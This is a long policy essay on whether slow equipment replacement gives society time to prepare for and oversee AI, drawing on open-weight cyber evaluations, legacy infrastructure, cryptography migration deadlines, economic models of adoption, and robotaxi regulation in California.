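The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. At first only a few companies have models with the capability, but cheaper models later catch up and many more people can use it. Society can use this interval to prepare for a capability that will probably spread anyway.

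Open-weight models offer a way to estimate the buffer. Their parameters are public, so people can download them, remove their safeguards and run them where no company can monitor or withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two such models with earlier closed ones. In 2026 the open models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

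The lower estimate comes from 70 short tasks that test particular cyber skills. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap between open and closed models may be slightly shorter.

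Price was not an obstacle either. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. With the two open models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and just over $1 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These buffers are tiny compared with equipment lives:

| Change | Time needed |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches earlier closed models on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
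| Tesla's Autopilot update reaches 90 percent of recalled cars | Under 4 months |
| Hospitals move to the new version of Epic's sepsis tool | Almost 3 years, and still incomplete |
| New vehicles become half of the American stock | 9 to 12.5 years |
| A factory controller or digital relay reaches retirement | 15 to 20 years |

Americans replace only 2 to 3 percent of their cars in 4 to 7 months. A defence that requires new equipment has almost no chance of spreading within the buffer. A software repair can spread in time if one company can send it to every affected machine, as Tesla did. If thousands of organisations each have to test and install it themselves, many will probably be late. Old machines that cannot receive repairs are a separate problem.

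The buffer also does not guarantee warning time. Attackers might steal a closed model or get around its safeguards long before an open one catches up. But a biological attacker would still need to acquire materials and skill after the information became available, which could add months or years.

Defenders who can use the newest models have one lasting advantage. At the current doubling rate, METR's time horizon grows two- to fourfold in 4 to 7 months. When an open model catches up with an old frontier model, defenders may therefore have one that can handle tasks a few times as long. That helps a bank with a large security team much more than a rural hospital that has not yet installed last year's security updates.

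If the recent gap held, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming that open models will reproduce the latest advances on the same schedule, because its comparison covered closed models only up to February 2026. They could take longer, but a utility that waits to find out may have only a few months left to replace equipment it expected to keep for another decade.

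## Does old equipment protect against AI attacks or invite them?

A utility that can't replace its equipment in time may still be safe if nobody can reach that equipment through a network. A mechanical relay from the 1970s has no software or data connection. An attacker would have to stand next to it to change anything, so keeping it in service for another decade doesn't help a remote attacker.

Old equipment is easier to attack if it is still connected but no longer gets updates. People usually call such machines legacy equipment, meaning that the maker has stopped repairing their software or that nobody can secure them to current standards. Any flaw that someone finds stays open until the owner disconnects or replaces the machine. If that takes ten years, slow turnover has delayed the defence by ten years without slowing the attacker.

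Both kinds of machine can be the same age and stand in the same substation, so the age of a capital stock is a poor measure of how exposed it is to AI attacks.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The companies could no longer trust their control systems, so they sent crews to the substations to work the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The attack had also damaged equipment that linked the substations to the control rooms, which were still not fully working more than two months later. In December 2016, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv, and staff again restored power manually, in little more than an hour.

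Ukraine's older way of running a grid clearly helped because the switches still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. Neither advantage really depends on the equipment's age, since a new circuit breaker can have a handle too, and a utility with very old switches may have dismissed the crews who once operated them.

Manual work also doesn't scale well. The 2015 attack affected about 30 substations. If one crew can restore three substations in six hours, restoring 30 in that time takes 10 crews, and restoring 3,000 takes 1,000. AI could make an attack on thousands of substations more likely, because models can now break into a hardened test network without human help and an attacker can run many copies of a model.

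### When the updates stop

Suppose owners keep a type of device for L years, its maker supports each unit for the first S years, and sales are steady. The share of devices in use without support is then

(L − S) / L

A device that is used for 15 years and supported for 8 goes without support for 47 percent of its service life. If its owner keeps it for 20 years, that share rises to 60 percent. Longer service lives therefore increase the unsupported share unless makers also extend support.

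There are few good official figures on how much equipment has flaws that its makers will no longer fix. The FBI warned in 2022 that more than half of the connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws, but it took the figure from a security company, and some of those devices may still have makers willing to fix them. Since March 2023, American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but this doesn't change the older devices. There doesn't seem to be a reliable national count for industrial controllers.

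The American government has gone further with network equipment. A fact sheet from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, warns that attackers working for foreign states get into networks and stay there through unsupported "edge devices", such as the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet. In February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove these unsupported devices. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list the affected devices and have one year to replace those whose support had already ended. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that the full set of deadlines spans 24 months.

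The order begins with an inventory, which suggests that many agencies didn't know what equipment they had. It doesn't bind private hospitals or utilities, but it does show that a government can force early replacement when the equipment is small and fairly cheap. Nobody could replace every protection relay in the country in a year, and even a year is longer than the 4 to 7 months open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones on cyber tests.

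In two 2025 attacks on health and energy systems, people or machines on site could carry on with part of the work after the network failed. In May, ransomware shut down much of the computer network of Kettering Health, which runs 14 medical centres in Ohio. Kettering cancelled planned procedures, and staff worked on paper until it restored the core of its records system about two weeks later. On 29 December, an attack in Poland cut communication between at least 30 wind and solar farms and local grid operators. The farms kept generating because they could run without instructions from a control room.

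### The CrowdStrike failure

Machines with the latest updates can also fail together. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but those computers had already received it. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

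Repair took much longer because many of the computers couldn't start normally and somebody had to fix each one in person. At 15 minutes per machine, repairs would take more than 1,000 years of full-time work. CrowdStrike reported that over 97 percent of its Windows installations were online again six days later. This was possible only because so many organisations had their own technicians.

The faulty CrowdStrike update involved no attacker and no AI, and computers without the company's software were unaffected. Owners still have reason to keep updating, because a flaw left open for years is usually a worse risk than a rare bad update. The trouble came from updating everything at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for this kind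 of update. These allow a few hours to catch a problem before it reaches every machine, much as slow turnover does over years.

### Encryption fixed in the factory

Cryptography is a good test of how old equipment affects defence, because nearly every connected device depends on it and some devices can't change it. Public-key cryptography is used for key establishment, which lets two machines agree on a secret key over an open connection so that nobody else can read what they send. It is also used for digital signatures, which let a machine check who wrote a message, such as a software update. Signatures are probably more important for cars, meters and medical implants, because anyone who could forge the maker's signature could pass off harmful software as a genuine update.

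Many such devices check a signature whenever they start. A small program in permanent memory runs first and uses a permanently stored key to check the rest of the software. The maker fixes both because an attacker who could alter them could turn off the check, but this also prevents the maker from altering them. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, advises buyers to ask vendors how to change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its built-in software. Buyers who learn that this requires replacing the circuit board can still choose another product.

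Small devices may also lack the processing power and memory for newer digital signatures. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes strict limits on both. A signature made with P-256, a common type, takes up 64 bytes, while one made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main American replacement, takes up 2,420. A meter that sends 10,000 bits a second would need almost two seconds to transmit the new signature, compared with a twentieth of a second for the old one. That delay is tolerable once a day, but not for every message on a busy network.

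Implants are also difficult to secure, because updating one can endanger the patient. In 2017 the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers with security flaws. The update took about three minutes, but patients had to visit a clinic. Past updates had completely disabled about 0.003 percent of devices. At that rate, about 14 would have failed if every patient had accepted the update. The FDA advised against removing the pacemakers just to get rid of the flaws.

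### The weaknesses that AI found

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

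Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies had also said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but urged industry to upgrade quickly. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't check how serious the problem is. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the competing guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, the family that includes P-256. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger curves and keys.

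Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms may serve as a stopgap where owners can't yet upgrade. If only the smaller curves are weak, some fixed devices could safely stay in use for years while others of the same age could not.

This is close to the best case for warning time. As far as the public knows, the researchers found the problem before anyone used it to cause harm, and they told the government promptly. A cloud company can respond to such a warning by changing its software, but the owner of a meter with fixed encryption can respond only by replacing the meter. A discovery in mathematics could therefore suddenly turn even a month-old, fully supported meter into legacy equipment.

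The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether a change of encryption will come too late. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to change the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. The change comes too late if

x + y > z

How long data must stay secret (x) matters because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already preparing to do this. A software update's signature normally contains nothing worth recording, so x is zero and the signature scheme only has to be replaced before attackers can break it. But when a device's encryption can't be changed, the migration time (y) is the rest of the device's service life, and the owner can shorten it only by retiring the device early. AI progress can shorten the time until the encryption is broken (z) at any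 point.

### Deadlines and service lives

The main American deadlines come from a June executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It requires federal agencies to change key establishment in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. National security systems have separate rules, under which all new purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain wants the most important work on its high-value and critical systems finished by the start of 2031.

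In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, published a final report on the change. NIST will disallow the older public-key algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up aggressively, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon bring its own dates forward.

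A device that enters service in January 2027 with encryption that can't be changed, and lasts L years, will remain in service L − 5 years past the 2031 deadline and L − 9 years past the 2035 deadline.

| Device bought in January 2027 | Typical service life | Years in use after 2031 | Years in use after 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug pump | 10 years | 5 | 1 |
| Pacemaker | About 10 years | 5 | 1 |
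| Electricity meter | 15 years | 10 | 6 |
| Factory controller or digital relay | 15 to 20 years | 10 to 15 | 6 to 11 |
| Car | 18 years | 13 | 9 |

Older equipment is already partway through its life, but much of it will last too. At recent scrappage rates, between half and two thirds of today's American cars will still be on the road at the end of 2035. Many of them can get new encryption for their main software, though probably not for the permanent program that checks that software.

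None of these dates directly applies to a family's car or a private hospital's drug pumps. The executive order only tells agencies to help the owners of critical infrastructure plan their own change. Even agencies under a direct order can be very late. Hurst cites a security upgrade to the internet's address system, which federal agencies had to adopt by December 2009. Some federal domains still lack it almost 17 years later, even though the upgrade hardly depended on replacing old machines.

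Adding new encryption is also not enough, because a device that accepts both old and new signatures is still exposed to anyone who can forge the old kind. Hurst makes the same point about the certificates that computers use to recognise each other. The danger falls only as owners switch off the old method, and the last few machines that need it can keep everyone else from doing so. A utility might have new software in 95 percent of its meters and still have to accept old signatures for the other 5 percent.

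Waiting for devices with the new algorithms may not solve the problem, because those algorithms may need changing too. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research that made it somewhat less confident in the long-term security of two of the new standards. Outside cryptographers found no threat to systems in use, and NIST says it remains confident in its standards. Still, a car built in 2027 with a post-quantum algorithm that can't be updated would need that algorithm to stay secure until about 2045.

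### Designing equipment that lasts

Manual controls protect people when the software fails, but only if someone can reach the controls and knows how to use them. Staffing is probably the largest cost. It takes about five full-time workers to keep one position filled day and night. If each worker costs a utility $100,000 a year, keeping ten two-person crews on duty around the clock costs $10 million a year. Crews who do ordinary maintenance and are on call for emergencies cost much less, though they take longer to arrive. Crews also need to practice by running part of the network by hand on a normal day.

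Some jobs can't be done manually. Nobody can trip a relay in a fraction of a second, and a passenger can't take over a robotaxi that has no steering wheel. The equivalent of a manual backup for these jobs is a simple automatic device that works without the main computer, such as a mechanical pressure valve or a separate emergency brake. Somebody has to inspect these extra parts for decades, though they may never be used.

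An organisation that separates its networks loses much of the convenience it bought connected equipment for. Suppose a utility disconnects 1,000 substations and sends a technician to each one every three months to install updates. At half a day per visit, this would take 2,000 working days a year, or about nine full-time technicians. Urgent repairs would also take weeks instead of hours. A one-way link is a useful compromise because it lets measurements out but no commands in, although the control room then can't operate the switches remotely.

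Disconnecting equipment makes most sense when its manufacturer no longer updates it, because the owner gives up less by doing so. A hospital can't completely isolate an old scanner, because doctors need its images, but it can put a newer computer between the scanner and the network to pass on images and block everything else. Isolation can also fail. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control system was not connected to the internet.

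Long update support lets owners keep a working machine without giving up security. The cost per unit depends mostly on how many units the maker sells. If it costs $1 million a year to keep engineers and test equipment for one model, ten extra years add $200 to the price when 50,000 units share the cost, but $20,000 when only 500 do. A legal requirement would therefore be cheap for electricity meters and expensive for specialised factory machines. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act generally sets a minimum of five years for connected products, with longer support for products that people use longer. Cars and medical devices come under other rules. A promise of 20 years of updates is worth little if the maker goes bankrupt in year 12, unless another company has the source code and the right to use it.

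Support has to include updates to the encryption itself, or the maker may one day have a software update that it can't deliver safely. This requires spare memory, a faster processor and a secure way to replace the keys and algorithm that check new software. The extra chips would be a tiny part of a car's price, but in an implant they would shorten battery life, and the replacement mechanism could also fail inside a patient. A pacemaker's maker might reasonably keep the encryption fixed, limit the device to short-range communication, and rely on surgeons replacing it in about ten years anyway.

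## Does the delay leave enough time for oversight?

Equipment that is easy to update lets people fix a fault faster, but the fix is only the last step of a response. Somebody first has to notice the fault, and somebody with authority has to decide what to do about it. Counting from the day the first units enter service, a deployment lag is long enough for oversight only if

time until serious harm > detection time + decision time + remedy time

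Suppose a driving system with a dangerous fault enters every new American car at once. Investigators need a year to find the fault, and the government needs two more to ban the system. If the same number of cars is replaced each year, about 45 million cars have the system by the time of the ban. If the system's share of new sales instead climbs from zero to 100 percent over ten years, about 7 million do. If serious harm begins when a tenth of all cars have the system, the ban comes a year after the harm begins in the sudden launch, but about three years before it would begin in the gradual one.

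Slow turnover delays the danger, but it can also slow the remedy, because cars sold before a ban stay on the road. This hardly matters if the maker can disable the system with an update. If the cars need new parts, their long service life prolongs the danger.

Decisions can take much longer than repairs. The American government took 16 years to require stability control after its introduction. Tesla's Autopilot is a closer precedent for AI. The first known fatal American crash with Autopilot in use happened in May 2016. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, opened another in August 2021, and obtained a recall in December 2023. Most of the cars had the new software within months of the recall, more than seven years after the crash.

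### The economic case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a formal argument for adopting AI slowly. In its model, every sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage at least as large as what the technology produces there, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

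Society starts with a probability μ₀ that the technology is the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, so every quiet year is mildly reassuring. After t years without a disaster, the probability is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a planner acting for the whole of society should let a sector switch when

N − O > μλη [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

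N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss. The chance of a disaster at any moment is μλ, and η is the probability that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The brackets contain the long-run cost of being stuck, which is the lost output of the old technology plus the damage (d times N), minus what the new technology still produces. The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ, and the old and new technologies improve at rates gₒ and gₙ.

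In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the new technology initially has a 20 percent probability of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. The condition above implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, and that only half should have switched by year 35. The probability that the technology is dangerous falls only to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3 percent after 40.

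In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should spread even more slowly. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A more capable technology also does more damage, and when future gains are very large, starting a few years later forgoes relatively little. Private firms would switch too early because they ignore much of the damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman consider remedies that include taxes on use and a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

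Capital turnover is a poor substitute for their planner. The planner starts slowly and speeds up as society becomes more confident, whereas a feature fitted to every new car spreads through the fleet fastest at the beginning, when people know least about it. The planner also starts with the least dangerous uses, but turnover is fastest for short-lived equipment, which includes military drones that last only weeks.

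The numbers are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about them. A more important weakness for the argument about warning time is that learning in the model doesn't depend on adoption. A society that used no AI would become reassured just as quickly as one that used it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, and note that in practice early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk.

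### Learning by using AI

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that assumption. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption and, if it is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially assigns probability μ to AI being harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so nobody learns anything by waiting.

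If people can abandon AI once they discover the harm, the planner should adopt it fully in the first period when

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

Here β is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the same proof give a plus.) If the planner could not learn, the limit would be b/d. If the damage is four times the benefit and β is 0.9, learning raises the limit from 25 to 39 percent. If the probability of damage is 35 percent, the planner should adopt AI even though it expects more harm than good at first, because it can stop if it finds out that AI is harmful.

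The result is less clear-cut if adoption is irreversible. With the same numbers and a 20 percent chance of harm, the best level of adoption in the first period falls from 100 percent to about 70 percent, because the planner can't undo it later. With a 27 percent chance of harm, the chance to learn raises the best level from zero to about 45 percent.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm without releasing the product. It works best when the laboratory closely resembles the real world, as it does for many physical products, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. Researchers can use a test track to check whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, but they would find it much harder to reproduce how thousands of drivers, police officers and road crews will behave around driverless cars.

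For machines, however, the amount of use matters more than the share of the stock. Waymo's share of American driving is tiny, but its cars cover about 240 million miles a year. A fault that appears once in a million miles would appear 240 times a year. At Waymo's current mileage, a fault that appears once in 10 billion miles would take about 42 years to appear, on average, while a fleet of 6 million robotaxis would encounter it 36 times a year. A small fleet therefore still reveals common faults, but it provides much less evidence about rare ones.

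### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. If the chance of a failure in any mile is F, the number of failure-free miles needed to show with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of doing so. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

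It takes much longer to measure the death rate accurately. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need about 96 deaths to estimate it within 20 percent, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites another RAND estimate, that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement over human drivers. It also argues that the statistical approximation behind such estimates is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

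The table shows how long this would take Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and Waymo's current and planned fleets at 60,000 miles per car per year.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles | 100 test cars | 4,000 robotaxis | 20,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 14 months | 3 months |
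| A death rate 20 percent below the human one | 5 billion | 230 years | 21 years | 4 years |
| Its own death rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 37 years | 7 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. Some of the evidence about how often the cars cause deaths therefore has to come after release, when paying passengers and the people around them are already exposed to the risk.

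Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. The test also requires that nobody die, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo doesn't seem to have been at fault, but Waymo's own comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles to test its effect on deaths.

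The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent lower, or 841 fewer crashes. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95 percent less common. Waymo adjusts the human figure upward because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

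Outside researchers have reached a similar result with less data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The institute did its own analysis, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash reports.

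Waymo's cars therefore appear to have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have on the same city streets. The comparison leaves out freeways, covers cities that get hardly any snow, and combines every version of Waymo's software. If Waymo released a new version every month, each would drive about 20 million miles before the next. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes, enough to make a large change noticeable, but an average of only 0.2 deaths. An update that made fatal crashes several times more likely could easily go unnoticed until Waymo had replaced it.

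### What waiting costs

If Waymo's cars are this much safer, keeping them off the road allows injuries they would have prevented. The 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add by the end of 2027 would drive about 960 million miles a year. At 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles, delaying all of them by a year would lead to roughly 3,000 more injury crashes.

That estimate is probably too high, because almost half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a rider and may not replace any human driving. If only the miles with riders replace human miles, the estimate falls to about 1,200 injury crashes. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles without passengers, so the true figure is probably between the two. Both estimates assume that Waymo's safety record would hold in new cities.

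A delay can still be worthwhile if it prevents greater harm. Suppose waiting a year had a one in ten chance of revealing a fault in time to prevent a fleet-wide failure. To justify the wait, the failure would have to cause between 12,000 and 30,000 injury crashes, or around one for every car held back. That threshold is high enough to make a general slowdown of Waymo's service on city streets hard to defend on safety grounds alone. The same calculation can't be made for a driving system without a comparable safety record, because nobody knows how many injuries it would prevent, if any.

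Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing a system slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion. The result depends on the first system being at least slightly safer than people, and regulators can't confirm that it causes fewer deaths until the cars have driven a very long way.

### Cruise and Waymo in California

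California has had two clear chances to act on early evidence about driverless cars. In August 2023 the state allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

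The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It received the full video on 13 October, about halfway through that period. Cruise had the footage from the start, and the DMV accused the company of leaving out the dragging when it first described the crash. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Detection time therefore depended on the company's honesty as well as its cameras. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

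This is a success for oversight, because the regulator stopped the service while the fleet was still small. The fleet was small mainly because of money, permits and immature technology, and slow equipment replacement contributed little.

The Waymo case is less reassuring. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, and restrictions and corrective actions followed. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent a recurrence. It also paused freeway rides for more than two months. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

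The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, six days after the construction closure incident, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The public did not hear about the order until 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo told Newsweek that the incidents near the construction site had involved no injuries or collisions. The company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though the order applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

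Detection and decision were both fast here, and the ban came before anyone was hurt in a construction zone. The remedy was weaker. Waymo knew about the fault, had issued a recall and had more than five months to fix the problem, but its cars still entered another construction zone. Estimates of remedy time can therefore be much too short if they count only the time until the first update. A good overall record can also reveal little about safety in a particular setting, since Waymo's 271 million miles of safety data exclude the kind of road where the fault appeared.

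California could act this quickly because a driverless service needs the state's permission to operate. The DMV's order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. For privately owned cars with driver assistance, the federal government usually has to investigate and establish a defect first, as it did with Autopilot.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. These reports lead to action. In May 2026, according to Covington, the agency opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi company operating in Texas, after reviewing its crash reports and video of several incidents. The crashes involved basic driving tasks such as changing lanes and responding to stationary objects.

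But the reports are a poor way to compare companies, because the rules don't require companies to disclose how far their cars have driven. Between 2021 and 2024, IIHS counted 89 crashes involving Waymo cars that people would probably have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out whether the other companies' cars crash more often than Waymo's.

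The analysis also took a long time. Researchers had to remove duplicate reports and judge from the descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and only 22 percent of the 736 they assessed met that standard. The institute published its results in July 2026, about 19 months after the period they cover. By then Waymo had driven more than five times as many driverless miles as the study included. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

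In 2025 the government eased the reporting requirements, partly by raising the threshold for minor damage. Although this reduced oversight, it also made the reports more comparable with those for human drivers. From June, the revised form also left out the postcode of each crash, which made it harder to link crashes to particular streets. NHTSA restored the field in September.

More ambitious plans have made little progress. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles. Covington reports that industry comments had suggested few companies would join, while safety advocates considered a voluntary programme too weak. The agency issued its general guidance on automated driving in 2017 and last supplemented it in 2020, and new guidance was still to come. A United Nations body approved international rules for automated driving in June with American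 support, but the rules would have no legal force in the United States until NHTSA wrote its own regulation.

Federal regulators have used the early years to build a working system for detecting individual incidents, but not a reliable way to measure risk across companies. The most useful improvement would be an inexpensive one, requiring every company to report its driverless miles each month, by city and software version. Researchers could then calculate crash rates without waiting for companies to volunteer the figures.

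### Europe's moving deadline

The European Union wrote its AI rules before most of the products arrived. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers of such products must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and monitor the AI after sale. These duties were due to apply from August 2027.

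In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement to August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that manufacturers would use to show compliance weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed a deadline in 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the later date in May 2026. The law's main duties for these products would therefore begin four years after it entered into force. That is several times longer than the adaptation buffer before open-weight models catch up on cyber tests.

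Because equipment is replaced slowly, the one-year postponement will affect oversight for longer than a year. The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital scanner sold in July 2028 could therefore stay outside these rules until about 2038. If hospitals replace a tenth of their scanners each year, each year of postponement means they buy another tenth under the old rules.

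Older rules already provide some protection. Medical devices need approval under separate European law. Cars fall mostly outside the act's direct requirements, and European vehicle law covers the approval of their updates. An early rule without workable standards might also have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Still, the Union had an unusual head start and spent part of it waiting for standards.

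### If the warning comes too late to go back

A warning is less useful once people depend on the system it concerns. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know little about its effects, and that by the time they understand those effects, it is hard to change. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman write that chatbots in secondary schools may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

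Dependence also grows as people and institutions adapt to the machines. Drivers find other jobs, hospitals stop training staff to work without the software, and a city may cancel bus routes that few people use. This lengthens both the decision and the remedy in the oversight condition, because officials hesitate to order disruptive measures and replacements take time to build. California could ban Waymo from freeways in six days partly because riders had other ways to travel. If robotaxis drove a tenth of all American miles, a nationwide suspension would interrupt about 330 billion miles of travel a year, and regulators would probably demand much stronger evidence before ordering one.

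Gans points out that the design itself can become entrenched. Military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor design, and civilian power companies then inherited one that wasn't necessarily the safest or most efficient. If AI developers all follow one approach and its dangers appear late, there may be no good alternative to switch to. Gans suggests public funding for other approaches while the leading one is still spreading.

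Slow turnover partly answers this objection because it keeps old equipment in service. If every new car came with a faulty system, about 85 percent of cars on the road would still not have it after three years. Few software products leave a reserve like this. A hospital that moves all its wards to a new records system may have only paper to fall back on. But the reserve of old equipment shrinks every year, and conventional lorries can't replace driverless ones if the people who drove them have retired.

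Regulators also have options short of removal. California barred Waymo from one kind of road but left its city service running, which kept most of the benefit and made the decision easier. Before each large expansion, regulators could require companies to show that they can switch off a function without stopping the whole service. Building in that ability is much cheaper with 4,000 cars than with 4 million.

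### What accidents can teach about other dangers

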